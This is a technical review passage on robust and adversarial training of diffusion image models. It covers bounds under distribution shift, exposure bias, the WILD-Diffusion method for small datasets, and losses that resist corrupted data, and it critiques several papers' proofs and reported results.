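Their estimator does not solve a min-max problem. It takes the n training points, adds a broad Gaussian "blanket" centred on zero, and computes the exact score of this mixture after noising. If the data lie within distance D of zero, the blanket has variance D²/d in each direction and counts as much as

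M = e^{d/2} · (1 + D²/(d(e^{t_0} − 1)))^{d/2}

training points. Its purpose is to keep the estimated density from being too small in places that the sample missed. With d = 3, D = 1.5 and t_0 = 0.05, M is about 277, so the blanket gets 5% of the weight when n = 5,000. The radius r doesn't appear in the formula, so the same estimator works without anyone knowing how large the shift will be.

No method can improve on the rate. For the lower bound on the shift term, Luo and colleagues let P be uniform on a cube and add a fine ripple to its density along one direction. A second alternative has peaks where the first has troughs. Both are within distance r of P, and the training data come from P, so the sample carries no information about which one the model will be evaluated on. Their scores deviate from P's in opposite directions, so any estimate close to one is far from the other. The ripples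 have a wavelength between 4π√t_0 and 6π√t_0, which is short enough that moving a little mass changes the score a lot and long enough that the noise does not smooth the ripples away.

The lower bound holds when t_0 is at most about 0.006 and r is at most √t_0. It matches the upper bound in rate, but its constant is about 0.00025 and the upper bound's is 2, a factor of about 8,000. A second construction, with small bumps in roughly t_0^{−d/2} separate cells, shows that the first term is also unavoidable.

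If the data lie in an unknown k-dimensional subspace, using a modified estimator replaces d with k in the first term. The shift term stays the same because the shifted data may lie outside the subspace.

The error in the samples has the same two parts. If the sampler stops at t_0, its worst-case KL divergence from the noised Q is at most a constant times 1/(n·t_0^{d/2}) + r²/t_0, and again no method has a better rate. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are much closer here. The shift part is at most r²/(e^{t_0} − 1) for the paper's estimator and at least 0.117 times that for any method, so a better method could reduce it by a factor of at most 8.5 for the hardest P.

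Luo and colleagues illustrate the theory with four points in three dimensions, shifted in 12 directions. The errors stayed below the upper bounds and grew roughly in proportion to r² once the shift dominated. In the bounds, the error from the shift exceeds the sampling error above r ≈ 0.05 for n = 5,000 and above r ≈ 0.0005 for n = 50 million. The example does not test how tight the bounds are, because shifting all the data by one vector is much milder than the worst case in the ball.

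### Whether a worst-case objective is needed

These results weaken the case for robust objectives when shifts are small. The noise in the diffusion process provides robustness, and a method that does not use r reaches the best possible rate for every r up to √t_0. Stopping the sampler earlier has a larger effect than any adversary could. Doubling t_0 roughly halves the error due to the shift but leaves more noise in the samples.

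When r is very small, worst-case training can improve little on ordinary training, even in the constant. Suppose a network has learned the score of noised P exactly. If the adversary can move each clean point x by δ(x), it can also move it by −δ(x), and after noising the two moves change the score by nearly equal and opposite amounts. Any adjustment to the network that helps against one move hurts against the other, so the ordinary solution is optimal to leading order in r. The last column of the Gaussian table shows the small gain that remains.

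Widening the model to allow for a shift helps much more when the shift is large. Let P put all its mass at 0 in one dimension, and measure the worst-case KL divergence of the samples at t_0. The exact model of noised P has a worst case of ½ρ², where ρ² = r²/(e^{t_0} − 1), and a Gaussian widened to allow for the shift has a worst case of ½ log(1 + ρ²). The two are almost identical at ρ = 0.1, but they are 0.50 and 0.35 at ρ = 1, and 50 and 2.3 at ρ = 10. In d dimensions the widened model's worst case is (d/2) log(1 + ρ²/d), so it improves much on the exact model only if the movement per dimension is large compared with the remaining noise. In images, a shift that large would visibly change most of the pixels.

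We can also learn little from the theory about practical sample sizes. With d = 3,072 and t_0 = 0.01, the factor t_0^{−d/2} is 10^{3,072}. The blanket would then outweigh any real training set, and the optimal estimator would generate Gaussian noise. Trained networks do far better because images have structure that the theory does not assume, and we can't use the theory to determine whether adversarial training would help a network learn that structure.

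The strongest remaining argument for adversarial training is that it may correct errors that ordinary training misses. Luo and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can represent their estimator, but not that training will find it. Their guarantee carries over to a network only if its score is close to the estimator's at every point in space, including points far from the data. Ordinary training controls the average error on noised samples of P, and a network with a low average error can still be badly wrong at a nearby point that P rarely produces. Adversarial training searches for such points. Correcting the errors there is worthwhile only if they are large enough in real networks to outweigh the pull towards wider data, which tripled the explicit loss in the Gaussian example.

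## Robustness at each denoising step

Researchers first identified exposure bias, the mismatch between a model's training inputs and the inputs it generates itself, in language models. *SOAR* (2026) describes scheduled sampling as a partial remedy for those models. This method replaces some real tokens with the model's predictions during training.

Wang and colleagues propose training diffusion models with DRO. The network's inputs during sampling should be close to its training inputs, so a network that does well on every distribution near the training distribution should also do well during sampling. They state that this DRO problem is equivalent to adversarial training. Their proof does not establish that, but their adversarial objective is exactly DRO over a different ambiguity set, and it improves the generated images in most of their tests.

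### How errors build up during sampling

*Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two sources of error. The network's predictions are imperfect, and the sampler replaces a continuous process with a limited number of steps. Each error makes the next prediction less accurate, so the errors compound.

Ning, Sangineto and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* by adding noise to real 32 × 32 ImageNet photographs up to a chosen level and running the sampler back from there. They used ADM, a popular diffusion model from 2021. The FID was 0.98 after 100 sampling steps, 1.81 after 300 and 3.54 after 1,000. A perfect sampler would recover the right distribution from any noise level, so the increase is accumulated error. However, the FID would rise even if each step added a new error that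 later steps neither enlarged nor corrected, so the experiment does not isolate the part of the error that comes from unfamiliar inputs.

The error may have a predictable direction. In *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a trained network images that were noisier than the stated noise level, and it predicted larger noise than it should. They then compared its predictions during 2,000 sampling runs with those on real noised images from CIFAR-10, and found that the predicted noise was larger during sampling at every level. They infer that the sampler's states are usually too noisy for their time step.

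### The argument for a worst case

Let q(x_t) be the distribution of real images noised to level t, and p_θ(x_t) the distribution of the sampler's states at that level. The error of one sampling step is

L_t = E_q[ KL( q(x_t | x_{t+1}) ‖ p_θ(x_t | x_{t+1}) ) ],

where x_{t+1} is a real noised image. Applying the chain rule for KL divergence to the pair (x_t, x_{t+1}) in both orders gives

KL(q(x_t)‖p_θ(x_t)) ≤ KL(q(x_{t+1})‖p_θ(x_{t+1})) + L_t.

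Each step t adds its error, L_t, to the bound. With 1,000 steps and an error of 0.001 at each, the bound is 1 plus the error from starting at pure noise.

This bound is a weaker argument for robustness than it may seem, because L_t is an average over noised real images. If the sum of L_t over all steps is small, the final divergence is small, even when the sampler's inputs differ from those images. Wang and colleagues reply that the errors are large when the sampler takes few steps, because x_t given x_{t+1} is then far from Gaussian, while the model's step is Gaussian. But adversarial training keeps the Gaussian step, so it cannot remove that error. The bound is also uninformative for deterministic samplers, because their steps put all the probability on one point, which makes L_t infinite.

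From here the argument runs as follows:

1. The sampler's states are close to real noised images, in the sense that KL(q(x_{t+1})‖p_θ(x_{t+1})) ≤ η.
2. Training should therefore minimise the step error under the worst joint distribution q̃ of x_t and x_{t+1} for which KL(q(x_{t+1})‖q̃(x_{t+1})) ≤ η and x_t still has the distribution q(x_t). The network then learns to bring slightly wrong inputs back to the right distribution.
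3. If this robust loss is at most η at every level, and so is the starting error, then KL(q(x_0)‖p_θ(x_0)) ≤ η. Errors no longer accumulate.
4. Some perturbation δ_t, which depends on the image and the noise, makes the DRO problem equivalent to noise prediction with input x_t + δ_t and target ε + δ_t/σ_t (Theorem 1).
5. With probability at least 1 − √(2σ_t²/η), the entries of δ_t have absolute values that sum to at most η (Proposition 6).
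6. Since δ_t is unknown but probably small, training can use the worst perturbation up to a fixed length:

min over θ: Σ_t E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ η of ‖ε_θ(x_t + δ, t) − ε − δ/σ_t‖² ].

### Gaps in the proof

The DRO problem limits the distribution of x_{t+1} and fixes that of x_t, but it does not restrict how the two are paired. Even at η = 0, the adversary can make them independent. The noisier image then contains no information about the less noisy one, so no network can denoise it. If x_t is Gaussian with variance 1 in each pixel value and the network's step has variance 0.01, the robust loss is at least 47 per pixel value. The guarantee against accumulation requires a robust loss of at most η, so it never applies for small η.

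In the appendix, Wang and colleagues narrow the set by requiring q̃ to agree with q on the joint distribution of x_0, …, x_t, and on the distribution of x_t given x_0 and x_{t+1}. Except at the final step to x_0, these conditions leave the adversary no choice. For a fixed x_0, x_t is a linear function of x_{t+1} plus independent Gaussian noise. Adding the same Gaussian noise to two different distributions always gives different results, so only the original distribution of x_{t+1} produces the required distribution of x_t.

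The proof then changes the network's target to the clean image x_0 and replaces the limit on the distribution of x_{t+1} with a limit on its distribution given x_0 (Lemma 1). By the chain rule, the divergence between the conditional distributions, averaged over x_0, is at least as large as the divergence between the overall distributions. The two limits are not equivalent, however, because the overall divergence places no upper bound on the average conditional divergence. For example, if the clean values are −1 and 1, equally often, and the adversary swaps their noisy versions, the overall distribution is unchanged and its divergence is zero. The average conditional divergence is 2a_t²/σ_t², which is 3.6 at σ_t = 0.6 and about 20,000 at σ_t = 0.01.

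The perturbation in Theorem 1 exists almost by definition. If there is a worst-case distribution of noisy images, we can pair its images with the original noisy ones and call the differences δ_t. But the worst case depends on the network, so δ_t changes with θ. Training against a δ_t found for one network is ordinary training on a single shifted data set, and the adversary can then choose another shift, as in the earlier example with two Gaussian models. A worst-case distribution may also not exist. A ball of this kind with η = 0.1 lets the adversary put 9.5% of the probability anywhere, so if the network's estimate of the clean image grows without limit far from the data, the adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large.

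Proposition 6 relies on Talagrand's inequality, W_1(q̃, q) ≤ √(2σ²·KL(q̃‖q)), which holds if q is Gaussian with variance σ². The Gaussian must be the second argument of the divergence, but it is the first in the ball used by Wang and colleagues. Suppose q is a standard normal distribution and q̃ moves 9.5% of its mass by 1,000. KL(q‖q̃) is then about 0.1, so the misapplied inequality gives a W_1 distance of at most 0.45, when the actual distance is 95. Reversing the divergence in the ball's definition would repair this step, but the sampler would then need a small KL(p_θ‖q), and the bound on accumulated error controls KL(q‖p_θ).

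The proposition would be weak even if the inequality applied. It uses η both as the radius of the KL ball and as the limit on the length of δ_t. At σ_t = 1, a probability of 90% requires η = 200. The proof also omits a factor of √d that Talagrand's inequality needs in d dimensions when length is measured by the sum of absolute values. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

The last step of the argument replaces a perturbation that is probably short with one that is always short. Because the loss is a squared error, a few long perturbations can contribute most of it. The final objective excludes them, so it is not an upper bound on the original DRO problem.

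### The ambiguity set that fits the objective

The final objective does solve a DRO problem. After the move to x = x_t + δ, the shifted target ε + δ/σ_t equals (x − a_t x_0)/σ_t. The loss is therefore

ℓ_θ(x_0, x) = ‖ε_θ(x, t) − (x − a_t x_0)/σ_t‖²,

a fixed function of the clean image and the noisy one. Wang and colleagues write the loss this way in their appendix, to show that their objective has the usual form of adversarial training. Let P_t be the joint distribution of clean images and their noisy versions, and make the cost of changing x_0 infinite, as for labels. For a network that is continuous in its input, the W∞ theorem then gives

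E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ η of ℓ_θ(x_0, x_t + δ) ] = sup over W∞(Q, P_t) ≤ η of E_Q[ℓ_θ(x_0, x)].

Each noise level has its own ball, in which the clean images stay fixed.

This ball may not contain the sampler's states. Suppose that the real noised data follow N(0, 1) and that the sampler's only error is a standard deviation of 1.01. The optimal transport map between the two distributions moves each x by 0.01·|x|, which has no upper limit, so the W∞ distance is infinite. A ball with η = 0.04 covers all but about 0.006% of these moves. The W_2 distance is only 0.01, so a W_2 ball would suit exposure bias better.

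In the earlier Gaussian example with a_t = 0.8, the ordinary noise predictor is 0.6·x_t. Under the worst-case objective with η = 0.1, the best linear predictor is about 0.667·x_t. This predictor treats more of the input as noise, so its score is that of narrower data. The adversary that moves clean images instead pulled the score towards that of wider data.

### The training algorithm

Running PGD for every update would be slow, so Wang and colleagues use a cheaper scheme by Shafahi and co-authors:

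1. Draw a clean image, a noise level and the noise, and set δ = 0.
2. Compute the loss at x_t + δ and, in a single backward pass, its gradients with respect to δ and θ.
3. Move δ by a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and take an ordinary training step on θ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K updates on this draw, then start again with a new one.

Each update takes about as much computation as in ordinary training. The algorithm has no projection and no explicit η, but the length of δ is at most (K − 1)α when the network trains on it. The first of every K updates uses the unperturbed input, so with K = 3, a third of the updates are ordinary training updates.

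The perturbations are tiny compared with the noise at most noise levels. The best setting on CIFAR-10 was α = 0.1, with K equal to 3 or 5, which limits δ to a length of 0.2 or 0.4. The Gaussian noise in x_t has a typical length of 55σ_t, or 33 at σ_t = 0.6. The adversary therefore has a noticeable effect only in the last part of sampling, when little noise remains. Perturbation size may also explain why Briglia and colleagues got much worse images from a related penalty on clean CIFAR-10 data. At σ_t = 0.6, they let each pixel value move by about 0.4, which allows a total perturbation length of more than 20.

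### Consistency models

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to consistency models, which turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single step. A diffusion model defines a deterministic path from each noisy image to a clean one, and a consistency model f_θ(x, t) should give the same output at every point on that path. To train it, the developer takes a noisy image x_{t+1}, uses a pretrained diffusion model to estimate the next point x_t on its path, and penalises the distance between f_θ(x_{t+1}, t+1) and f_θ(x_t, t). If the path points were exact and the squared distances summed to L over T steps, the W_1 distance between generated and real images would be at most √(T·L).

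The pretrained model and the numerical solver both make errors, so the adversarial version searches within distance η of the estimated x_t for the point with the largest penalty. If the true x_t is always within that distance, the search includes it, and the worst-case loss is at least as large as the exact loss. The W_1 bound then holds with the worst-case loss in place of L. This argument needs no KL ball and is much sounder than the one for diffusion models.

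The argument is less sound when only the average error is small, which is the case Wang and colleagues treat. They add a term for errors longer than η and state that it vanishes as the steps shrink. But summing this term over T steps and applying the W_1 bound multiplies it by T², a factor their theorem omits. If the step length is proportional to 1/T, the solver's contribution approaches a constant instead of zero as T increases, and the contribution of a fixed error in the pretrained model grows.

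The algorithm also differs from the objective in where it applies the perturbation. To keep training stable, f_θ learns to match a slowly updated copy of itself, and the algorithm perturbs only the copy's input. The gradient step therefore trains f_θ on ordinary inputs, with targets computed from perturbed ones, so any extra robustness has to come about indirectly.

### Results

For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ADM networks on CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 ImageNet. They compared adversarial training with plain fine-tuning and with the random Gaussian perturbations of Ning and colleagues, using the same number of updates for each. The table gives some of the FIDs. IDDPM adds fresh noise at each step, like the sampler described at the start, while DPM-Solver is deterministic.

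| Data, sampler and steps | Plain fine-tuning | Gaussian perturbation | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM, 5 | 36.91 | 47.57 | 37.15 |
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM, 10 | 21.94 | 20.09 | 15.88 |
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM, 50 | 4.34 | 3.42 | 3.34 |
| CIFAR-10, DPM-Solver, 10 | 5.29 | 6.80 | 4.81 |
| CIFAR-10, DPM-Solver, 50 | 3.12 | 10.91 | 3.01 |
| ImageNet, IDDPM, 5 | 78.87 | 67.12 | 45.65 |
| ImageNet, IDDPM, 50 | 5.26 | 3.83 | 4.01 |
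| ImageNet, DPM-Solver, 5 | 27.82 | 32.43 | 17.36 |
| ImageNet, DPM-Solver, 50 | 4.15 | 9.68 | 4.34 |

Adversarial training had the lowest FID in 37 of the 40 combinations of data set, sampler and number of steps. The exceptions were IDDPM with 5 steps on CIFAR-10, where it did not help, and both ImageNet samplers at 50 steps. The largest gains came with few steps. On ImageNet with 5 DPM-Solver steps, the FID fell from 27.72 for the original network to 17.36, while plain fine-tuning made no difference.

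The images also improved on other measures. On ImageNet, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) was higher than for ADM in all 20 combinations, by 0.02 to 0.06. Recall (how much of the real data's variety the model covers) changed by −0.04 to +0.02. A classifier trained only on generated CIFAR-10 images labelled 91.6% of real test images correctly, compared with 91.0% for one trained on images from ordinary ADM.

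The results depend heavily on the size of the perturbation. With 10 IDDPM steps on CIFAR-10, the FID was 25.48 at α = 0.05, 15.88 at α = 0.1 and 27.57 at α = 0.5. Plain fine-tuning gave 21.94, so two of the three settings did worse than no adversary. The poor result at α = 0.05 is odd because the method would be expected to approach ordinary training as α shrinks, although it still reuses each draw K times. The differences may partly be chance, since the comparison gives only one figure for each setting.

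Wang and colleagues trained a text-to-image consistency model based on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with and without the adversary. On 30,000 captions, adversarial training lowered the FID from 25.43 to 23.34 with one sampling step and from 12.62 to 10.68 with eight, and slightly raised a score for how well the images matched the captions. One-step generation never feeds the model's output back into it, so the one-step gain cannot come from reducing exposure bias during sampling. The adversary may have improved the distillation, but the experiment did not compare it with random perturbations of the same size.

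### Random noise instead of an adversary

Ning and colleagues' method is much simpler. They replace the training input with

y_t = a_t x_0 + σ_t(ε + 0.1ξ),

where ξ is a second draw of Gaussian noise, and keep ε as the target. This takes two extra lines of code and no extra computation. They trained their networks from scratch, and the FID with 1,000 sampling steps fell from 2.99 to 2.76 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.65 to 2.98 on 128 × 128 photographs of faces. It improved on all five data sets at every number of steps from 80 to 1,000.

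The paper justifies Gaussian noise by showing that the error in the network's estimate of the clean image is close to Gaussian. But that error does not measure how far the sampler has strayed, because it includes uncertainty that no network could remove, since many clean images are compatible with the same noisy one. The factor of 0.1 came from a search over several values.

The training target matters more than the noise in the input. When Ning and colleagues used equally noisy inputs but trained the network to predict all the noise in them (scaled to unit variance), the FID on CIFAR-10 rose to 3.25. Wang and colleagues also adjust the target to match the perturbed input, but they get better images. Their perturbations are adversarial and mostly far smaller, so either difference could explain the better results. Testing small random perturbations with an adjusted target would distinguish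 between these explanations, but neither paper does so.

In the Gaussian example, Ning and colleagues' perturbation lowers the slope of the best noise predictor from 0.6 to 0.598, whereas the adversarial objective raises it to 0.667. Because these changes are in opposite directions, the two methods can hardly be correcting the same systematic error in the same way.

The comparison in the table may also be unfair to the Gaussian method, which seems to suit some training set-ups much better than others. With 200 steps of DDIM, another deterministic sampler, Wang and colleagues' version of the method had an FID of 8.44 on CIFAR-10, against 4.22 for plain fine-tuning. Ning and colleagues' network, trained from scratch with the method, scored 4.27 with 1,000 deterministic steps, against 4.29 for ordinary training.

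### What could explain the gains

The gains are largest with few steps, which fits the DRO account because larger steps lead to larger errors in the sampler's states. But adversarial training may also help for a simpler reason, by making the network's estimate of the clean image less sensitive to the input. In the Gaussian example, the estimate changes from 0.8·x_t to 0.75·x_t. A DDIM step is exact if this estimate stays constant during the step, so a less sensitive estimate should make large steps more accurate even if every step starts from an input that matches the training distribution.

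Wang and colleagues compared their algorithm with three-step PGD, a stronger adversary, at the same number of updates. PGD was slightly better with 50 DDIM steps (3.37 against 3.42) but worse in the other three tests, including 10 steps of DPM-Solver (7.60 against 6.05), and it took 2.6 times as long. The stronger adversary should have helped if protection against the worst case were what mattered. Their algorithm may do better because it uses unperturbed inputs for a third of its updates.

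Ning and colleagues obtained most of their gain without any perturbation, using penalties meant to make the network smoother. Penalising the slope of the noise prediction lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 2.99 to 2.80, and penalising large network weights instead lowered it to 2.82. The slope penalty had a very small coefficient, which probably explains why it did not ruin the images, whereas Briglia and colleagues' penalty for changing predictions did.

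Corrections that leave the network unchanged can also reduce much of the error. A sampler by Ning and co-authors scales down the predicted noise. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps, the plainly fine-tuned network had an FID of 2.52 with this sampler and 4.34 with IDDPM. Adversarial training lowered the FID only slightly with the scaled sampler, to 2.48, but lowered it to 3.34 with IDDPM. With 10 steps, it improved the scaled sampler's FID more, from 17.03 to 14.68. A method by Li and co-authors gives the network a different time step that better matches the state. With 5 DDIM steps, its FID was 26.94, compared with 26.38 for adversarial training and 34.28 for ordinary ADM. These results fit Yu and colleagues' finding that the sampler's states are systematically too noisy. Yu and colleagues correct these states during sampling without retraining, and report that this also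 improves models that already have a remedy for exposure bias.

More recent methods train on the sampler's actual errors. *ReflexFlow* (2025) and *Exposure Bias Can Alleviate Itself via Directional and Frequency Rectification* (2026) study flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to data. Both methods simulate one sampling step during training and use the resulting drift to correct the network. The second paper reports that the sampler's states lack coarse, low-frequency structure at fairly high noise levels, where a perturbation of length 0.2 would be negligible. *SOAR* takes states from the model's own sampling runs and trains the network to correct them.

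Such methods need no ambiguity set because they target the distribution that the DRO problem was meant to cover. A worst-case objective could still be useful if the simulation misses important errors. For example, a one-step simulation starts from a noised real image, so it omits all errors from earlier steps.

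## Diffusion training with scarce or corrupted data

Developers can simulate sampling errors, but not the photographs missing from a data set of only 100. DRO was designed for this second kind of uncertainty. In *WILD-Diffusion*, Wang, Zhang and Ding (2026) use it to train diffusion models on small data sets. They first trained ordinary models on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and found that the FID fell to a minimum and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. With fewer images, the minimum came earlier and the final FID was higher. To counter this, they train on worst-case versions of the images alongside the originals.

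### The algorithm

WILD-Diffusion uses the penalty form of DRO, with a movement cost of ½‖x′ − x‖². It works as follows:

1. Train in the usual way for the first fifth of the epochs (passes through the data).
2. For each training image x, draw a noise level t. Starting from x, take K = 5 steps of gradient ascent on ℓ_θ(x′, t) − ½γ‖x′ − x‖², with γ = 1 and a step size of 0.01.
3. Store the images reached.
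4. Train on real and stored images in equal numbers, drawing a new noise level for each update.
5. After m = 20 epochs, replace the stored images by repeating steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 adds five passes per image every 20 epochs, or a quarter of an ordinary epoch's computation. Training took 1.21 times as long as usual. That figure makes sense only if the stored images replace half of the real ones in step 4, because adding them would nearly double the computation in every later epoch. In that case, the network sees each real image about 40% less often than in ordinary training.

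Storing the moved images fixes them before the training noise is drawn, which avoids a problem with adversaries that see the noise. The network still learns the score of a proper noised distribution, obtained by adding noise to an even mixture of real and moved images. But a stored image was hard for one noise level and an earlier version of the network, so it may no longer be close to the worst case.

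The penalty has almost no effect at these settings. Suppose the loss near an image has a constant gradient g. The penalised loss then peaks at a distance of ‖g‖, but five steps reach only 0.049‖g‖, compared with 0.050‖g‖ without the penalty. The exact solution for γ ≈ 20 would be at about the same distance. The penalty's small effect may be why the FID changed little when Wang, Zhang and Ding varied γ. The method still resembles a W_2 adversary with a small radius, which also moves each image in proportion to its gradient.

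### What the theory covers

Wang, Zhang and Ding state that the penalised problem has the same optimal value as DRO over a ball of radius ρ. The two values are equal only after adding γρ and minimising over γ, as they do later in their proof of the error bound. In the earlier two-point example with a W_2 ball of radius 1, the penalised loss at the best γ is 3.41, and the radius term adds 2.41 to give the worst case of 5.83. Leaving out the term doesn't change the best θ for a given γ. But they chose γ for its FID, so they do not know which radius it corresponds to. They also assume that the ball contains the true distribution, so it would have to allow moves long enough to turn the training photographs into new ones.

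The gradient formula behind the algorithm assumes that the penalised loss is strongly concave in x′, which with this cost requires γ to exceed the largest second derivative of the loss. For a network that maps every point near a training image back to that image, the unweighted noise-prediction loss is a_t²‖x′ − x‖²/σ_t², with a second derivative of 2a_t²/σ_t². This is above 1 whenever σ_t is below about 0.82, so the assumption fails at γ = 1 for most noise levels. Gradient ascent would not find the high losses nearby either, because it starts exactly at x, where the gradient is zero. The method therefore has to start before the network has memorised its data, so the warm-up should not be too long.

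The main theorem bounds the total variation distance between the generated distribution and the data distribution. One term in the bound is proportional to

√(γρ + E[φ_γ(x)] + O(1/√n)),

where φ_γ is the penalised worst-case loss and the average is over the training images. For a given γ and network, the bound grows with the radius, so it gives no reason to expect better images from a larger ball. The theorem also assumes that the error in the learned score is at most ε everywhere. Under that assumption the worst-case loss is at most ε over any ball, so the theorem assumes the robustness that the training is supposed to provide.

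### Results with few images

The table shows the FID for ordinary training, followed by the FID with WILD-Diffusion. DDPM++, NCSN++ and ADM are network architectures.

| Data and network | 20% of the data | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM++ | 13.91 → 12.14 | 6.62 → 6.02 | 1.97 → 1.93 |
| FFHQ, NCSN++ | 9.38 → 7.89 | 5.04 → 4.60 | 2.57 → 2.54 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces), NCSN++ | 11.63 → 10.07 | 5.81 → 5.36 | 3.70 → 3.65 |
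| LSUN-Church, ADM | 7.74 → 6.98 | 5.79 → 5.13 | 4.66 → 4.47 |

The gains are consistent and largest when data are scarce, but they are modest compared with the gains from more data. The improvement at 20% is equivalent to having about 18% more images for CIFAR-10 and 29% more for FFHQ, based on interpolation between the 20% and 50% columns on a logarithmic scale. The differences on the full data sets are small enough that they could be due to chance.

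Wang, Yi and colleagues' per-step adversarial training, which targets exposure bias, scored 13.63 on 20% of CIFAR-10. Moving the clean images therefore helped more than moving the noisy ones, as we would expect when data is scarce.

Wang, Zhang and Ding also trained on 100 photographs of Barack Obama. Without pretraining, the FID fell from 37.10 to 34.52. With a model pretrained on FFHQ, they reached 12.54, compared with 13.00 for the best earlier method. They calculated FID against the training images, so a model that only copied the 100 photographs would score close to zero. A lower FID could therefore mean more memorisation.

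In one of two ablations on FFHQ, replacing the Wasserstein distance with the KL, χ² or α-divergence gave a worse FID at every data size, with the largest gap when data were scarce. These divergence balls cannot contain new images, as *3D-Learning* (2026) also points out, so the ablation mainly compares changing the training images with reweighting them.

The second ablation used ordinary augmentation on 20% of the data. The baseline FID was 10.02 and WILD-Diffusion scored 8.57. Mixup, which averages pairs of images, scored 10.21, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, 10.43, and Cutout, which blanks out a square, 10.25. These are weak competitors because a generative model learns to produce the blended and blanked images too. *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) treats Mixup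 as a special case of locally perturbed data within Wasserstein DRO, so the ablation does not cleanly separate DRO from augmentation. A more informative comparison would use random perturbations of the same length as the adversarial ones.

### Does wider support reduce memorisation?

Wang, Zhang and Ding attribute the gains to "support expansion". The moved images cover points that the training set lacks, which is meant to bring the training distribution closer to the true one and discourage memorisation.

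Covering more points is not enough to produce new faces, because over many refreshes the moved images form only a small cloud around each original. As with robustly trained flows, an unrestricted network would then produce nothing but slightly blurred training images, so any new faces must come from how a real network generalises.

The network also learns to reproduce the perturbations. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trained diffusion models on data that included images altered to fool a classifier. Classification accuracy on the generated images fell in direct proportion to the share of altered training images. Perturbed images make up half of WILD-Diffusion's later training data, so its samples should contain similar changes, although these may be too small to matter.

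The lower FID on subsets has at least two other possible explanations. Replacing half of the real images means the network trains on each one fewer times, which could delay overfitting even if the replacements were only randomly perturbed. Targets that change every 20 epochs are also harder to memorise than fixed ones. Training for longer with the same number of passes over the real images would test the first explanation.

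DRO does not reliably prevent overfitting in classifiers either. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that Wasserstein DRO still suffers from robust overfitting because it ignores statistical error. Their method adds a KL term to the ambiguity set to account for that error. Wang, Zhang and Ding cite the paper as evidence for the opposite claim, that DRO does reliably prevent overfitting.

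The most relevant measurement in *WILD-Diffusion* comes from DreamBooth, which teaches a text-to-image model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a handful of pictures. One score measures how much that dog leaks into pictures of other dogs. WILD-Diffusion reduced this score from 0.493 to 0.478, while resemblance to the intended subject rose slightly. This suggests a little less overfitting, but the score does not measure copying of training images.

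Briglia and colleagues looked for copies of training images after applying their own form of adversarial training to all of CIFAR-10. They generated 50,000 images with each model and compared them with the training images in the feature space of DINOv2, an image-recognition network. A similarity above 0.9 roughly means that two images are the same. The adversarially trained model produced fewer near-copies, but its images had also lost fine detail, which can lower their similarity to a training image even if the model has memorised that image's outline.

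### Corrupted images reverse the aim

A hard example may represent something the model has yet to learn if data are scarce but correct, but it may be one to ignore if some images are corrupted. Outlier-robust training gives hard examples less weight because they may be corrupted, whereas DRO gives them more.

Suppose 5% of a data set is corrupted and the model's loss is higher on those images than on the rest. The worst case in a KL ball of radius 0.1 raises their share to 17%, and CVaR with α = 0.2 raises it to 25%. The same KL ball also contains the clean distribution, because removing all the corrupted images produces a divergence of only log(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05. A method that chose the best-case distribution in the ball could therefore give the corrupted images no weight.

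The DRO guarantee still holds in this example. The clean distribution is in the ball, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the clean loss. But minimising that bound makes the model use more of its capacity on corrupted images.

With a W∞ ball, by contrast, the adversary makes both clean and corrupted images harder but cannot change their proportions, so the corrupted images remain 5% of the data. WILD-Diffusion likewise makes one perturbed copy of every image, so it gives corrupted images the same weight as clean ones.

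Loss is also an unreliable sign of corruption. A network that has learned to recognise handwritten digits on a black background can probably denoise them more easily than photographs. If such digits end up in a set of photographs, a method that discounts high losses could increase their share of the training weight. A rare but genuine group can have high losses for the same reason as a corrupted one, and no rule based on loss alone can protect the genuine group while discarding the corrupted one.

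### Discounting large errors

One way to limit the influence of outliers is to change how the loss grows with the error. Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, replace the squared error with

H_c(u) = c²(√(1 + u²/c²) − 1),

applied to each coordinate u of the error. (They call the constant δ.) For errors much smaller than c, this is close to ½u². For much larger ones it grows in proportion to |u|. Its slope is u/√(1 + u²/c²), which never exceeds c in size. With c = 1, an error of 0.1 has almost the same influence as under ½u², but an error of 10 has only a tenth of it.

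However, minimising this loss no longer gives the exact score. Suppose that, for some noisy input, the noise is 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. Minimising the squared error gives the mean, 0.2, which the score formula needs. As c approaches zero, minimising the pseudo-Huber loss gives a value that approaches the median, 0.

Khrapov and colleagues therefore vary c with the noise level. They keep c small at high noise, where they consider the model most vulnerable to outliers, and raise it to 1 at low noise, where accurate scores matter for fine detail. Reversing this schedule gave the worst results.

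They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on seven small image sets, replacing up to 45% of each set with unrelated pictures, and measured how much this corruption reduced the similarity between generated images and clean ones. At 45% corruption, the scheduled loss did better than squared error on five of the seven sets. On one set of landscapes, similarity fell by 0.38 with squared error and by 0.06 with the scheduled loss. On another set, similarity did not fall with squared error but fell by 0.22 with the scheduled loss, so the method can also do harm. In a speech experiment with 16 recordings of the intended speaker and four of someone else, the scheduled loss produced fewer samples that sounded unlike the intended speaker.

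### Leaving outliers out of the transport plan

Dao, Ta and colleagues (2023), in *A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset*, use optimal transport to discard outliers. An ordinary transport plan has to account for all the mass in both distributions, however far some of it must move. Unbalanced optimal transport lets the plan leave mass out at a price:

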